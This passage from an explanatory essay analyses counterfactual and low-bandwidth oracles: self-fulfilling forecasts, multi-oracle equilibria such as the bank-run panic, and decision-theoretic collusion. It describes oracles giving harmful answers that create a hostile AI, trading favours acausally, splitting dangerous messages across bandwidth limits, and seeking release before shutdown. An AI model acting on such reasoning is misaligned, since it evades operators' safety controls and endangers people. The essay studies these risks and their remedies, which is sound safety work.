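Asking about chips and laptops together under this formula is safe, because an erasure leaves people with neither answer. But the operators have to write the whole list of questions in advance, so it can't include a follow-up prompted by one of the answers.

One entry in *Contest* has the oracle answer further questions after an erasure. If an erasure hid the oracle's answer to the main question, a person would work out their own answer, with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and an automatic system would then compare the two answers. Another participant asked whether the oracle might slant its help to make the person's final answer easier to predict. The reply was that an oracle concerned only with its score on the current question would have no reason to, and that one with broader concerns would be a problem anyway. The operators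 want to predict what an assisted person would conclude, so they intend the erased world to contain other answers. They lose nothing by giving up the baseline, but they depend heavily on the reward being episodic.

### An oracle that assumes it does not exist

If the trouble comes from people knowing they can ask an oracle, one might train it to predict a world in which it does not exist. Hudson and Treutlein argue that even a single oracle trained this way can make a self-fulfilling forecast. The question itself is strong evidence that people want an oracle's answer, so in a world without this oracle they would presumably build another and ask that. The replacement would also predict a world in which it does not exist, where people build a replacement for it, and so on. Only the first oracle is real, but each oracle's forecast depends on the next one's answer, so the hypothetical answers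 affect the real one.

In the chip example, let q be the probability that people build a replacement and read its answer before the price is known. If q is the same at every stage, the oracle's answer o satisfies o = 100 + q × 0.5 × o. The answer is 100 when q is zero, 133.3 when q is one half, and 200 when q is one.

The time needed to build an oracle limits the length of the chain. Suppose building one takes a year, and the question is about the price in five years. The hypothetical replacements arrive after one, two, three and four years, since a fifth would be too late. The last answers 100, the one before it 150, then 175 and 187.5, and the real oracle answers 193.75. For a question about next month, nobody could build a replacement in time, so the answer stays at 100. The method is therefore more promising for short forecasts, provided no other oracle is already ready to be switched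 on.

Erased episodes provide evidence about how people behave when an answer is missing, but not about a world without the oracle, so nobody can check the oracle's estimate of q against an outcome. Hudson and Treutlein make the broader point that no random draw could resolve a question in such a world and turn it into a training example.

### Messages relayed from the future

Prices can carry only a little information from an erased world, but some of the most useful questions for an oracle need text answers. One entry in *Contest* proposed that if the oracle stays silent, its operators should wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle tries to predict this message. In ordinary rounds the operators read the prediction, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of coming disasters.

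The same entry warned against extending the method into a "bucket brigade" that relays messages from further ahead. Suppose the operators ask an oracle the same question every week. If an erasure hides the first answer, they will usually read the second before writing their message, and they can copy it into that message. The second answer predicts a message written a week later, in a world where erasures have hidden both answers, and that message can include the third. A text can therefore travel back through as many weeks as there are links in this chain.

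The world at the far end of the chain is one in which every oracle's answer along the way was erased. With ten links and a 1% erasure probability, that world has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, but it still affects the first answer because each oracle predicts the world where its own answer is erased, however unlikely that is. The chip recursion has the same structure, since its starting value of 100 comes from a world where erasures have hidden every answer. In the chip market, a change to the last answer shrinks by about half at each step, while a message that people copy word for word doesn't shrink at all.

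A hostile AI system might arise somewhere in that sequence of silent worlds and take control of what people write. An accurate oracle, even with no hostile aims of its own, would then report the hostile system's message, and people in the ordinary world would read it. The hostile system could design the message to make them build such a system sooner. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai lists a related problem, in which the oracle predicts that a hostile agent will take over its training signal and so gives answers that benefit that agent.

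The worry extends to questions that don't mention messages. Another entrant to the competition suggested asking an oracle to predict the best posts on a research forum during some future period. Someone replied by asking what would happen if another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate their readers. The entrant suggested using a more secure forum, such as a research team's private one. That would make interference less likely, but it would not help if a hostile system had already taken control of the team.

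A hostile system in an erased world would also need a reason to send a message. The message would take effect only in a world where the erasure did not happen, so, as a reply in the thread pointed out, the system would have to give something up in its own world for a benefit in the other one. Decision theorists study this choice through a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a coin, you lose, and they ask you for money. Had you won, they would have rewarded you, but only if you are the kind of person who pays after losing. Only some reasoners would pay. A deliberate exchange between the oracles would raise further questions about how they reason.

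The relay requires long answers and a hostile system in the erased worlds that reasons in a particular way, so it is a much more speculative problem than the chip recursion, which needs only ordinary buyers and accurate forecasts. But the more the operators ask for detailed text about the distant future, the less they can rely on any of these conditions being absent.

### Waiting until the answer is known

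A commenter in *Contest* suggested the first precaution, which was to use only short-range oracles and never to use one while still within the prediction range of another. The commenter also saw that this needs worldwide coordination, that people would be tempted to bend the rule, and that today's forecasts would be safe only if people followed it in future.

A later reply led to a milder rule. If an erasure hides the answer of an oracle that predicts N days ahead, people stop using oracles for the next N days. Otherwise, they can use them as often as they like. The rule cuts the relay to a single link, because nobody in an oracle's erased world reads a later answer before the outcome is known. It also rules out retries and related questions during that time, so the first answer in the chip example returns to 100.

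How long the oracles are out of use depends on how often people ask questions. With one question a week, a 90-day horizon and a 1% erasure probability, an erasure comes about every 700 days, and the oracles are out of use for about 11% of the time. With ten separate questions a day, an erasure comes about every ten days of use, and they are out of use for 90% of the time. Lowering the erasure probability to 0.01% reduces this to about 8%, but again leaves very little training data. One proposal in the thread was "erasure insurance", which would compensate clients during a pause. The money might persuade a paying client to wait, but it wouldn't replace a forecast needed in an emergency, and the client could just as easily spend it on another company's oracle.

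The participants agreed that one link remains under the rule. A hostile system that arises on its own within the N days can still shape the outcome that the oracle predicts.

The rule also leaves earlier answers in place, so they can affect later ones when operators ask regularly. Suppose the operators ask about the same chip price every week and always stop after an erasure. The first answer is 100, and people usually read it. When the operators ask again, the oracle predicts what will happen if people see no new forecast and keep relying on the old one, so it answers 150. The next answer is 175, then 187.5. Each answer accurately describes the world as it stood when the operators asked, but that world increasingly reflects the previous forecasts.

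Heitzig proves that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and never falls when the forecast rises, asking repeatedly leads from the baseline to a self-fulfilling forecast. Which one it reaches depends on the baseline. The founder who starts at 40% ends up at 10%, because 40% is below the unstable forecast of 80% that separates the pessimistic outcome from the optimistic one. If her baseline had been 85%, she would have ended up at 90%.

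## Which answer do several oracles settle on?

When people keep asking a single oracle, each answer builds on another, so the baseline determines where the answers end up. Oracles that answer at the same time have no such order, and each one's best answer depends on the others' answers. Game theory handles this by looking for an equilibrium, which here is a set of answers where no oracle could raise its expected score by changing only its own answer.

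Each oracle still does best by reporting the expected value of F in its own erased world, so the answers o₁, …, oₙ are an equilibrium when

oᵢ = E[F | Eᵢ] for every oracle i,

where the average takes the other oracles' answers as given. Oracle i's own answer has no effect on the right-hand side, so each oracle always has exactly one best reply to the others. In the chip market, two oracles have a single equilibrium at 198.02. Other questions have more than one, and some have an equilibrium in which the oracles contradict each other.

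### A bank with two equilibria

Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run, which rises to 99% if people read a forecast of 50% or more. A single counterfactual oracle answers 10%, because that is the chance of a run when an erasure hides its forecast. In rounds without an erasure, people read the 10% forecast and the chance stays at 10%, so the forecast is correct there too.

With two oracles, each has an independent 1% chance of erasure. If oracle 2 answers 10%, people in oracle 1's erased world read either 10% or nothing, and the chance of a run is 10% in both cases. Oracle 1 therefore answers 10%. The same reasoning applies to oracle 2, so both answering 10% is the calm equilibrium.

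But suppose oracle 2 answers 50% or more. People in oracle 1's erased world read that answer 99 times out of 100, so oracle 1's best reply is

0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 10% = 98.11%.

Oracle 2's best reply to 98.11% is also 98.11%, so both oracles giving that answer is a second equilibrium. In ordinary rounds, people read two forecasts of 98% and the chance of a run is 99%. There are no other equilibria, because each oracle's best reply is either 10% or 98.11%, depending on whether the other's answer is above or below 50%.

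The oracles score better in the panic. A correct forecast p has an expected squared error of p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 in the calm equilibrium and about 0.019 in the panic. The table gives oracle 1's expected squared error for each combination of answers.

| | Oracle 2 answers 10% | Oracle 2 answers 98.11% |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle 1 answers 10% | 0.090 | 0.795 |
| Oracle 1 answers 98.11% | 0.866 | 0.019 |

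Neither oracle can lower its penalty by switching to the panic forecast alone. If oracle 1 switches to 98.11% while oracle 2 stays at 10%, the chance of a run in oracle 1's erased world is still 10%, so oracle 1's forecast is wrong and its penalty rises almost tenfold. Once both oracles forecast 98.11%, an oracle that returned to 10% alone would be giving the forecast its operators wanted, but its penalty would rise from 0.019 to 0.795, so neither has a reason to switch back alone.

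An oracle that is unsure what the other will say gives an answer between 10% and 98.11%. If it assigns probability q to the other oracle answering 98.11%, its best answer is 10% plus q times 88.11 percentage points. If each oracle considers the two possibilities equally likely, both answer 54%, which is enough to start the panic.

Erasing answers more often helps very little. The panic equilibrium exists as long as the best reply to a panic forecast is at least 50%, which requires people to read the other oracle's answer in only 45% of the erased worlds. With independent erasures, the operators would have to hide more than 55% of all answers to eliminate this equilibrium. With a third oracle, the panic forecasts are about 98.99% and slightly more accurate, with an expected squared error of 0.010.

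### Does a group of oracles search for self-fulfilling forecasts?

An equilibrium calculation finds which sets of answers are mutually consistent, but not which set the oracles will reach. Hudson and Treutlein describe one way of reaching an answer, which is easiest to follow when each oracle predicts a world in which it does not exist.

As in the chip market, each imagined world contains one fewer oracle, until none are left and the outcome is the baseline b. The last oracle in the chain answers b, the one above it answers f(b), and the next answers f(f(b)), where f is people's reaction to an answer. With n real oracles, their answer is the result of applying f to b a total of n − 1 times.

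This process stops changing only at a self-fulfilling forecast, so Hudson and Treutlein conclude that a system of counterfactual oracles "puts search power into finding one". Chip prices fit this description well, but they are a favourable case because there is only one self-fulfilling forecast and the answers converge on it from every starting point.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives an example in which no forecast is self-fulfilling. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half, and 1 otherwise. Suppose drivers avoid a road if they read that a jam is more likely than not, and jam it if they read a lower forecast or none. The table compares this road with the chip market, the bank, and the startup founder from Heitzig's example when each oracle predicts as if it were absent.

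| Question | One oracle | Two | Three | Four | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price | 100 | 150 | 175 | 187.5 | approaches 200 |
| Founder's chance of success | 40% | 31% | 23% | 17% | approaches 10% |
| Chance of a bank run | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a traffic jam | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | keeps alternating |

This process is at most a very limited search, because it repeats people's reaction a fixed number of times from the baseline and never compares candidate forecasts. The number of repetitions depends on how many oracles there are, however capable each one is. The founder's oracles never come near 90%, the other forecast they would move towards if they started close to it. The bank's oracles stay at 10%, although a forecast of 99% would also come true and would have a ninth of the expected squared error. On the road, the answer depends on whether the number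 of oracles is odd or even.

The oracles can therefore arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without preferring it. Hudson and Treutlein make a similar distinction for a single oracle whose readers always see its answer. Suppose that announcing an 80% chance of some event would make 80% correct, and announcing 30% would make 30% correct. An oracle that maximises its expected score chooses 80%, because 80/20 odds are more lopsided than 30/70 and so the outcome is easier to predict. An oracle that truthfully reports its probabilities has no reason to favour either answer, so something else must determine which one it gives. Hudson and Treutlein think training may well produce the truthful kind, since estimating a probability and reporting it is simpler than also working out which report would score best.

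This difference in motive matters less for counterfactual oracles. Once the other answers are fixed, even an oracle that maximises its score has only one best answer, the truthful one. A preference for the panic could affect the outcome only if an oracle were able to treat the other oracle's answer as depending on its own choice, which would amount to choosing an equilibrium on purpose.

Operators still have reason to worry about oracles that learn from erased episodes instead of reasoning about each other. Suppose both of the bank's oracles predict calm, until a fault makes oracle 2 publish a 60% chance of a bank run for a while. People read that 60% during oracle 1's erased episodes, and most of those episodes end in a run, so oracle 1 learns to answer 98%. Engineers then repair oracle 2 and retrain it on new erased episodes, in which people have been reading oracle 1's 98%. Oracle 2 correctly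 learns to answer 98% as well, so the panic continues after the fault is fixed.

### Oracles that contradict each other

For oracles with hidden answers, Hudson and Treutlein's claim that only self-fulfilling forecasts are stable holds almost exactly in the chip market but fails completely in the road example.

Suppose two oracles forecast the jam, each forecast has an independent 1% chance of being erased, and drivers who see only one forecast rely on it. Oracle 1 answers 100% and oracle 2 answers 1%. When oracle 1's forecast is erased, drivers read oracle 2's 1% or nothing, so they take the road and it jams, as oracle 1 predicted. When oracle 2's forecast is erased, drivers usually read oracle 1's 100% and stay away. The road then jams only in the 1% of cases where they read nothing, so oracle 2 is right too.

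Neither forecast is self-fulfilling, because announcing only the 100% forecast empties the road and announcing only the 1% forecast jams it. Yet neither oracle can improve its score, and in ordinary rounds drivers read two contradictory forecasts.

Ignoring the rare double erasures, two oracles are in equilibrium when o₁ = f(o₂) and o₂ = f(o₁). This holds when both give the same self-fulfilling forecast, but also when they give two different forecasts that f turns into each other. Such pairs cannot exist if f never falls as the forecast rises. If o₁ were below o₂, then f(o₁) could not exceed f(o₂), so o₂ could not exceed o₁, which is a contradiction. Hudson and Treutlein's claim is therefore nearly right for questions like chip prices and bank runs, where a higher forecast raises the outcome, but it can fail where a higher forecast lowers the outcome.

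Two identical copies with the same information cannot reach the contradictory equilibrium, because they always give the same answer. On this road, no shared answer works either. If both answer more than 50%, they should have answered 1%, and if both answer 50% or less, they should have answered 100%. If the drivers' response changed steeply but without a sudden jump, a shared answer close to 50% would work.

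### When learning oracles converge

Oracles built by machine learning would adjust to past outcomes and might never solve for an equilibrium. The theory of performative prediction covers whether several learners that adjust in this way converge. Each learner in that theory learns from data that its own model has affected, so it is not a counterfactual oracle.

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) considers several learners, or players, and splits the change in a player's expected loss when it changes its model slightly into two terms. One term measures how well the new model fits the existing data, and the other measures how the new model changes the data. At a stable equilibrium, only the term for fit has to be zero, whereas at a Nash equilibrium the sum of the two terms has to be zero.

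For a counterfactual oracle, the term for influence on the data is always zero, so the two kinds of equilibrium coincide. Results about stable equilibria therefore apply to counterfactual oracles whenever the results' other assumptions hold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that each player in the framework has its own data distribution. This also fits counterfactual oracles, because each has its own erased world even when all of them answer the same question.

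The main convergence result of Narang and colleagues requires three things:

- The players' losses must be curved enough, with a strength of at least α.
- The slope of player i's loss must change by at most βᵢ for each unit by which the data change.
- Player i's data must shift by at most γᵢ for each unit by which the players' models change.

These combine into

ρ = √(Σ (βᵢγᵢ/α)²).

Here ρ measures sensitivity, not erasure coupling. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by at most ρ. If ρ is 1 or more, an equilibrium may not exist.

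For the two chip oracles with squared error, α and both βs equal 2, and both γs equal 0.495, so ρ is about 0.70. The theorem applies but is conservative, since the distance is actually multiplied by 0.495 each round. If the 0.5 in the price formula were 0.9, ρ would be 1.26 and the theorem would no longer apply, although retraining would still converge. Convergence is no sign of safety here, because the pair moves quickly and reliably to 198, when the operators wanted 100.

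The theorem does not apply to the bank, because the chance of a run jumps at 50% and no finite γ can describe that reaction. It cannot apply to any question with several equilibria, since it implies there is only one, so it gives no guarantee when it matters which equilibrium the oracles reach.

When ρ exceeds 1, even finding a stable point can be hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) finds a sharp transition from tractable problems to PPAD-hard ones. PPAD is a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for its hardest problems. Hudson and Treutlein remark that a group's iteration might run out of computing power before it finds a self-fulfilling forecast. If the group is forecasting one probability, and that probability varies continuously with the forecast, halving the range twenty times is enough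 to locate a self-fulfilling forecast to within a millionth. With thousands of interdependent prices, the group could run out of computing power first.

Later work relaxes the assumptions. In *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025) argue that players can't estimate βᵢ if they don't know how the data will react. They replace βᵢ with a sensitivity that players can measure during retraining, and prove convergence when α is larger than the combined sensitivities. Their algorithm adjusts the players' loss functions to meet this condition. In experiments that included a game between prediction platforms, the algorithm reached equilibrium faster and with lower losses than existing methods.

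Under every proper scoring rule, an oracle's best reply is the expected value, so full retraining follows the same path whichever of these rules is used. To make a non-converging sequence converge, the operators would have to change the best replies, and the oracles would then no longer maximize their expected score by reporting what they expect.

### Cycles and chaos

Self-defeating forecasts can stop learners from settling on an answer. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, several agents, such as hedge funds, predict the same price, and each forecast pushes the price away from the predicted value in proportion to the agent's influence. The agents use linear models with squared error and update their weights using exponentiated gradient. The only stable point also minimises their total error, and the agents converge to it if their learning rates are small enough and some technical conditions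 hold.

For any fixed learning rate, however, there is a level of combined influence above which the process can become chaotic. The proof covers models with two weights that add up to one. Above this threshold, the process has cycles of every length, as well as uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly approach each other and separate. In one of the paper's simulations, the stable value of the first weight is 0.7, the combined influence is 14 and the learning rate is 0.05. If the first weight starts at 0.2, the formula gives 0.998, then 0.838, 0.394 and 0.985. Since influence adds up across agents, adding enough of them will push the total above the threshold, however low their learning rates are.

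A simpler example shows how much of this carries over to counterfactual oracles. Suppose several navigation companies each have an oracle and their own loyal users. The number of cars on a road is 100 minus half the sum of all the forecasts that people read, but never below zero. If we ignore the rare cases where two forecasts are erased at once, each oracle's best reply is 100 minus half the sum of the others' forecasts. If two oracles start at 100 and revise at the same time, they go to 50, 75, 62.5 and on towards 66.7. Three oracles doing the same alternate between 100 and 0 forever. Four do too, although they have an equilibrium at 40.

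Hiding an oracle's own answer removes only that oracle's influence from its data, so the instability can persist when there are many others. It also depends on when the erasures happen. The chaos proof applies to agents that start with identical models and update together, whereas independent erasures usually give each oracle a new training example at a different time. If the four navigation oracles update in turn, their first revisions are 0, 0, 50 and 75, the next are 37.5, 18.75, 34.4 and 54.7, and they continue towards 40. The cycle could return if companies saved up their erased episodes and all retrained on the same date.

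The recent paper *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* studies no-regret learners, whose average loss over time comes to be no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. It proves that a mixture of all the models such a learner has used is stable, meaning that no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data those models produced. The result extends to several players and needs no assumption about how people react or how the data depend on the models. It holds even when a player's own model has no effect on the data, so it covers counterfactual oracles that use no-regret learning on their erased episodes.

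The result does not determine which forecasts the mixture contains. Suppose the bank's two oracles disagree, with one answering 98% and the other 10%. If both retrain simultaneously on only their latest erased episodes, they swap answers each time and never agree. If they instead retrain on their whole history, then after two equal batches each has seen one batch with runs 98% of the time and one with runs 10% of the time. Both then answer 54%, which is high enough to make people panic, so both forecasts climb towards 98%. If people panicked only at forecasts of 55% or more, both forecasts would fall back towards 10%.

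## Could the oracles coordinate without communicating?

Both of the bank's oracles score better in the panic, but neither can cause it alone if it takes the other's answer as given. An oracle might instead reason that a similar oracle will make the same choice, and the two could then cause the panic without communicating.

People who worry about oracles colluding may mean any of three things. The weakest is that oracles influence each other's answers, as the chip oracles already do. Both predict accurately, and both forecasts end up near 198 without either oracle aiming for that. A stronger claim is that oracles might pick an equilibrium on purpose. For example, the bank's oracles might both forecast a run because they score better when they both do, though each forecast would still be the most accurate one available, given the other. The strongest claim is that oracles might trade favours,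 each giving a less accurate answer than it could to make another oracle's question easier.

### Three ways to choose

Whether an oracle would do the last two things depends on how it compares its options, which is the subject of decision theory.

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the theory's guiding idea as preferring efficacy to auspiciousness, which means judging an act by what it causes rather than what it indicates.

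Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. If people who act in a certain way usually end up well off, that is a reason to act that way, even if the act doesn't cause the good outcome.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes an alternative to both, which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Functional decision theory recommends the output that would be best if it appeared everywhere the function is computed, including in copies of the decision-maker and in accurate predictions of it.

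Causal, evidential and functional reasoners think differently about a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. You and your twin sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal reasoner defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so both twins defect and get $1,000 each. An evidential reasoner cooperates because doing so is evidence that the twin will cooperate too. A functional reasoner cooperates because the twin is running the same reasoning and so must reach the same choice, much as two working calculators on opposite sides of the world must agree on 6288 + 1048.

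Evidential and functional reasoners differ when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone's reasoning. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential reasoner won't smoke, since smoking would be a sign of the lesion, but a functional reasoner will, because the lesion isn't computing anybody's decision.

Philosophers still dispute functional decision theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, explaining why he thinks their account is wrong. Whether he is right doesn't matter much for the safety of oracles, because an oracle that really reasons this way is just as much of a problem for its operators even if the reasoning is mistaken.

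Two identical oracles at the bank are in the same position as the twins. A causal oracle that expects the other to answer 10% answers 10% too. An evidential or functional oracle compares only the cases where both give the same forecast, and it forecasts the run because that forecast has the lower penalty.

### A favour in the chip market

In the chip market the same reasoning produces a genuine favour, though a tiny one. At the usual answer of 198.02, each oracle's average penalty of about 97 comes entirely from uncertainty about whether people will read the other forecast. A lower forecast from oracle 2 would narrow the gap between the two possible prices and make oracle 1's question easier. If both oracles give the same answer o, each has an expected penalty of

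(100 − 0.505 × o)² + 0.002475 × o².

The first term is the squared distance between o and the average price in the erased world, and the second is the variance of that price. The sum is lowest at about 196.1, where the penalty is 96.1.

Causal oracles wouldn't both stay at 196.1. An oracle that expected the other to answer 196.1 would do best to answer 197.1, for a penalty of 95.2, so it would accept the favour without returning it. This is a prisoner's dilemma with about 1% of the penalty at stake. The favour also happens to move the forecast slightly towards the baseline of 100, which the operators would welcome.

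The oracles all score better when outcomes are easy to predict. Whether their cooperation harms people depends on which outcomes those are, so it isn't harmful by definition.

### Armstrong's exchange argument

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong argued that counterfactual oracles could act on this common interest in a much worse way, by using the rounds where people read their answers to help each other. An oracle has nothing to gain or lose in those rounds, so it could help another oracle if it expected the same in return.

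With two oracles and independent erasures at 1%, there are four cases.

| Whose answer is hidden | How often | What people read | Who earns a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.01% | Nothing | Both oracles |
| Only oracle 1's | 0.99% | Oracle 2's answer | Oracle 1 |
| Only oracle 2's | 0.99% | Oracle 1's answer | Oracle 2 |
| Neither | 98.01% | Both answers | Neither oracle |

In Armstrong's setup, each oracle can give an honest answer or a cooperative one. A cooperative answer leads the people who read it to create a hostile AI system. That system takes control of whatever the other oracle is forecasting and makes that oracle's cooperative answer score best. It can do this without breaking into the other oracle's box. If an erasure hides both answers, no such system appears and the honest answers score best.

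Write R(a; b) for oracle 1's expected score when its hidden answer is a and people read b from oracle 2. Oracle 1 does better if both cooperate than if both are honest when

R(cooperative; cooperative) − R(honest; honest) > ε₂/(1 − ε₂) × (R(honest; nothing) − R(cooperative; nothing)).

The left side is what oracle 1 gains when people read the other answer. The bracket on the right is what it loses when they read nothing, and the factor in front reflects how rarely that happens. At ε₂ = 1% the factor is about 0.01, so even a small gain outweighs a large loss. (If erasures are linked, the coupling ρ replaces ε₂ and the factor grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, which is why hiding both answers on the same occasions removes the exchange.)

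Some made-up scores between 0 and 1 show what kind of game this is. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.9 in an undisturbed world and nothing in a world that the other oracle's cooperative answer has changed. A cooperative answer earns 1 in such a changed world and nothing otherwise. Oracle 1's expected score in the rounds that count for it is then:

| | Oracle 2 is honest | Oracle 2 cooperates |
|---|---|---|
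| Oracle 1 is honest | 0.900 | 0.009 |
| Oracle 1 cooperates | 0 | 0.990 |

Both oracles do better by cooperating than by answering honestly as long as the erasure probability is below 10%. Their cooperation would harm people far more often than it would benefit the oracles, since in 98% of rounds people read two harmful answers and neither oracle gets any reward.

This game has two equilibria, as in the bank example, and the oracles score higher in the one that is bad for people. Armstrong called the honest pair of answers defection and the harmful pair cooperation, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma, though the payoffs don't fit one. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, but here an oracle whose partner cooperates scores 0.99 by cooperating and 0.009 by being honest.

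The hostile system turns an exchange of favours into this kind of game. Ordinarily each side would be tempted to accept a favour and give nothing back, as in the chip market. A system that controls the outcome can ensure that only the cooperative answer comes true. It could probably also find out what the oracles had answered, which is why Armstrong didn't regard this as acausal trade in the full sense. *"Fully" acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2019) defines that as a deal between two agents that cannot interact causally.

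The second oracle doesn't have to exist. A commenter on Armstrong's argument pointed out that an oracle unsure whether it is alone could still give an answer leading to a system that searches for other oracles and rewards those that would have done the same. Someone replied that this affects ignorant oracles more than knowledgeable ones, so the problem might appear early in development. Another participant thought the probability was not too high at first, because the answer would have to produce the hostile system before the other oracle's question was settled, and fit the necessary content into the available digits, of which a price forecast has few.

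### Why causal reasoning is not enough

Armstrong considered the precaution of building one's own oracle to reason causally, and accepted that two causal oracles wouldn't trade with each other. But somebody else may have built the other oracle, with a different design or weaker security.

Suppose oracle 1 is causal, oracle 2 is functional, and each knows the other's code. Oracle 2 commits to the cooperative answer before oracle 1 decides. Oracle 1 infers this from the code and treats it as a fixed fact about the world. Oracle 1 now gets 0.009 for honesty or 0.99 for cooperation, so it cooperates for purely causal reasons. Oracle 2 can follow a policy of giving the cooperative answer whatever oracle 1 does, without any device to bind itself in advance. It also has good reason to make this policy easy for oracle 1 to predict.

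The argument requires two equilibria. In the chip market, an oracle that committed to answering 196.1 would gain nothing, because a causal partner would answer 197.1. Offering the favour only if the other oracle returns it wouldn't help either. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a recent defence of a modified functional decision theory, explains that a causal reasoner can't treat a prediction of its own choice as linked to that choice, however often it sees the two agree. A causal oracle would therefore assume that its partner's prediction was already settled, and wouldn't give up accuracy to return the favour.

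Armstrong is also too reassuring about pairs of causal oracles, at least for the payoffs in his own example. Two causal oracles can't make a deal, and if they start out honest, they stay honest. But if each expects the other to cooperate, both will cooperate, just as the bank's oracles remained in the panic after engineers repaired the fault.

An oracle might not stay strictly causal, either. *ACDT* describes a causal reasoner that can add acausal arrows to its diagram of the world and tries to work out which diagram is correct. This reasoner seems to imitate functional decision theory in at least some standard problems. Such an oracle could start by ignoring its resemblance to other oracles and later learn to exploit it.

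### One oracle's choice as evidence about the others

An earlier comment on Armstrong and O'Rourke's work raised a related possibility that relies on evidence and doesn't require a partner to reciprocate. Suppose certain answers would each make later oracles more likely to go free, perhaps because one freed oracle would release the rest. An oracle considering such an answer might reason that earlier oracles faced the same choice and thought about it the same way. Giving the answer can't change what they did, but it is evidence that they did it too. It therefore raises the oracle's estimate of the chance that somebody will free it in the moments before its operators shut it down.

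The design leaves the oracle with little to lose by giving a harmful answer. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 in an erased round, the harmful answer scores 0, and being freed is worth 1. If 1% of rounds are erased, an honest answer earns only 0.009 per round on average. An evidential oracle would give the harmful answer instead if doing so raised its estimated chance of early release by more than 0.9 percentage points. If only 0.01% of rounds are erased, the rise would need to be more than just 0.009 percentage points.

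The weak point is the timing. A freed oracle would have to rescue the answering oracle between the answer and the shutdown, and the answering oracle would have to think this noticeably likely. Operators can make that interval very short.

Another commenter, replying to Armstrong's exchange argument, suggested that oracles could run into the same problem without using any decision theory. For example, two oracles might each simulate the world as it would be without them and report what happens, one forecasting share prices and the other crop yields. If reading either forecast would lead people to create the same hostile system, and that system would then make the other forecast come true, both oracles would be reporting accurately. Neither would be seeking reward or reasoning about copies of itself, so making them myopic or causal would not prevent the problem.

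This example shows that a harmful pair of forecasts can be consistent, but it gives no reason to expect that pair, since honest forecasts are consistent with each other too. If each simulated world contains one oracle fewer, the reasoning starts from a world with no oracles and reaches the harmful pair only if ordinary forecasts lead there step by step. If the simulations contain each other without end, something else has to determine the answer, and the example doesn't specify what.

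The commenter also proposed a repair in which each oracle would search its simulated world for every process with the same logical structure as its own and delete the outputs. This would be like simulating a world in which every attempt to compute the millionth digit of pi gives 7, and maths books print the same digit. In the chip market, both oracles would then answer 100. Another participant objected that deleting one oracle's output doesn't inform the other oracle of the deletion, and that whoever sets the question would have to describe the other oracle to specify this. Two companies that don't share their designs could hardly do that.

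### Low-bandwidth oracles and combined answers

The danger of combined answers is much more direct for the second type of oracle Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed, the low-bandwidth oracle. People always read its answers, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards. For safety, its operators allow it only a short list of answers, none of which should be able to do harm. In the most extreme version, it can answer only yes or no.

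Answers from several such oracles may be harmless separately but dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a list L can contain only safe answers while L × L, the set of all pairs from L, includes unsafe ones. Suppose the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so specifying one takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If they can judge the first half only once they have the second, both oracles may gain more by each supplying half of a dangerous message.

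Checking the combinations in advance soon becomes impractical. A list of 32 answers gives 1,024 pairs, which a team could review, but more than a million sequences of four.

These oracles don't need an unusual decision theory to collude. Armstrong later pointed out that if the second oracle sees the first one's answer, a causal first oracle can begin a dangerous message, correctly expecting the second to finish it. Both then get their reward in the same world. Counterfactual oracles lack this motive, because neither gains anything in the world where people read its own answer. Any benefit it gets in return for helping the other must come in a different world, so the exchange argument needs a link between their choices or a partner that can commit.

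If the oracles answer simultaneously and in isolation, neither can see the other's half and build on it. Armstrong judged causal low-bandwidth oracles safe in this setup but functional ones still dangerous, because each functional oracle could supply its half assuming the other would do the same.

### A rule for refusing every deal

Armstrong's remedy, which he called anti-FDT, was for an oracle to use functional reasoning to predict the others and causal reasoning to choose its own answer. The oracle first supposes that it and every copy or simulation of it will give the same default answer, and works out how the other oracles would respond. Then it holds their answers fixed and picks the answer that scores best, as if its choice had no connection with theirs.

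Suppose the default is the honest answer, with the made-up scores above. Oracle 2 expects oracle 1 to answer honestly, so it would gain nothing by cooperating. Oracle 1 takes oracle 2's honest answer as given and answers honestly too. The exchange never starts because oracle 1 does not treat its choice as part of a bargain.

The default has to be good. At the bank, a default of 10% leads both oracles to predict calm, but a default of 60% would make the other oracle answer 98.11%, and the best reply to that is also 98.11%.

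The rule also doesn't undo ordinary influence. In the chip market, suppose oracle 1 uses a default of 100. It predicts that oracle 2 will answer 149.5, so it answers 174.0. That is closer to the baseline than 198.02, but only because oracle 1's calculation stops after two steps.

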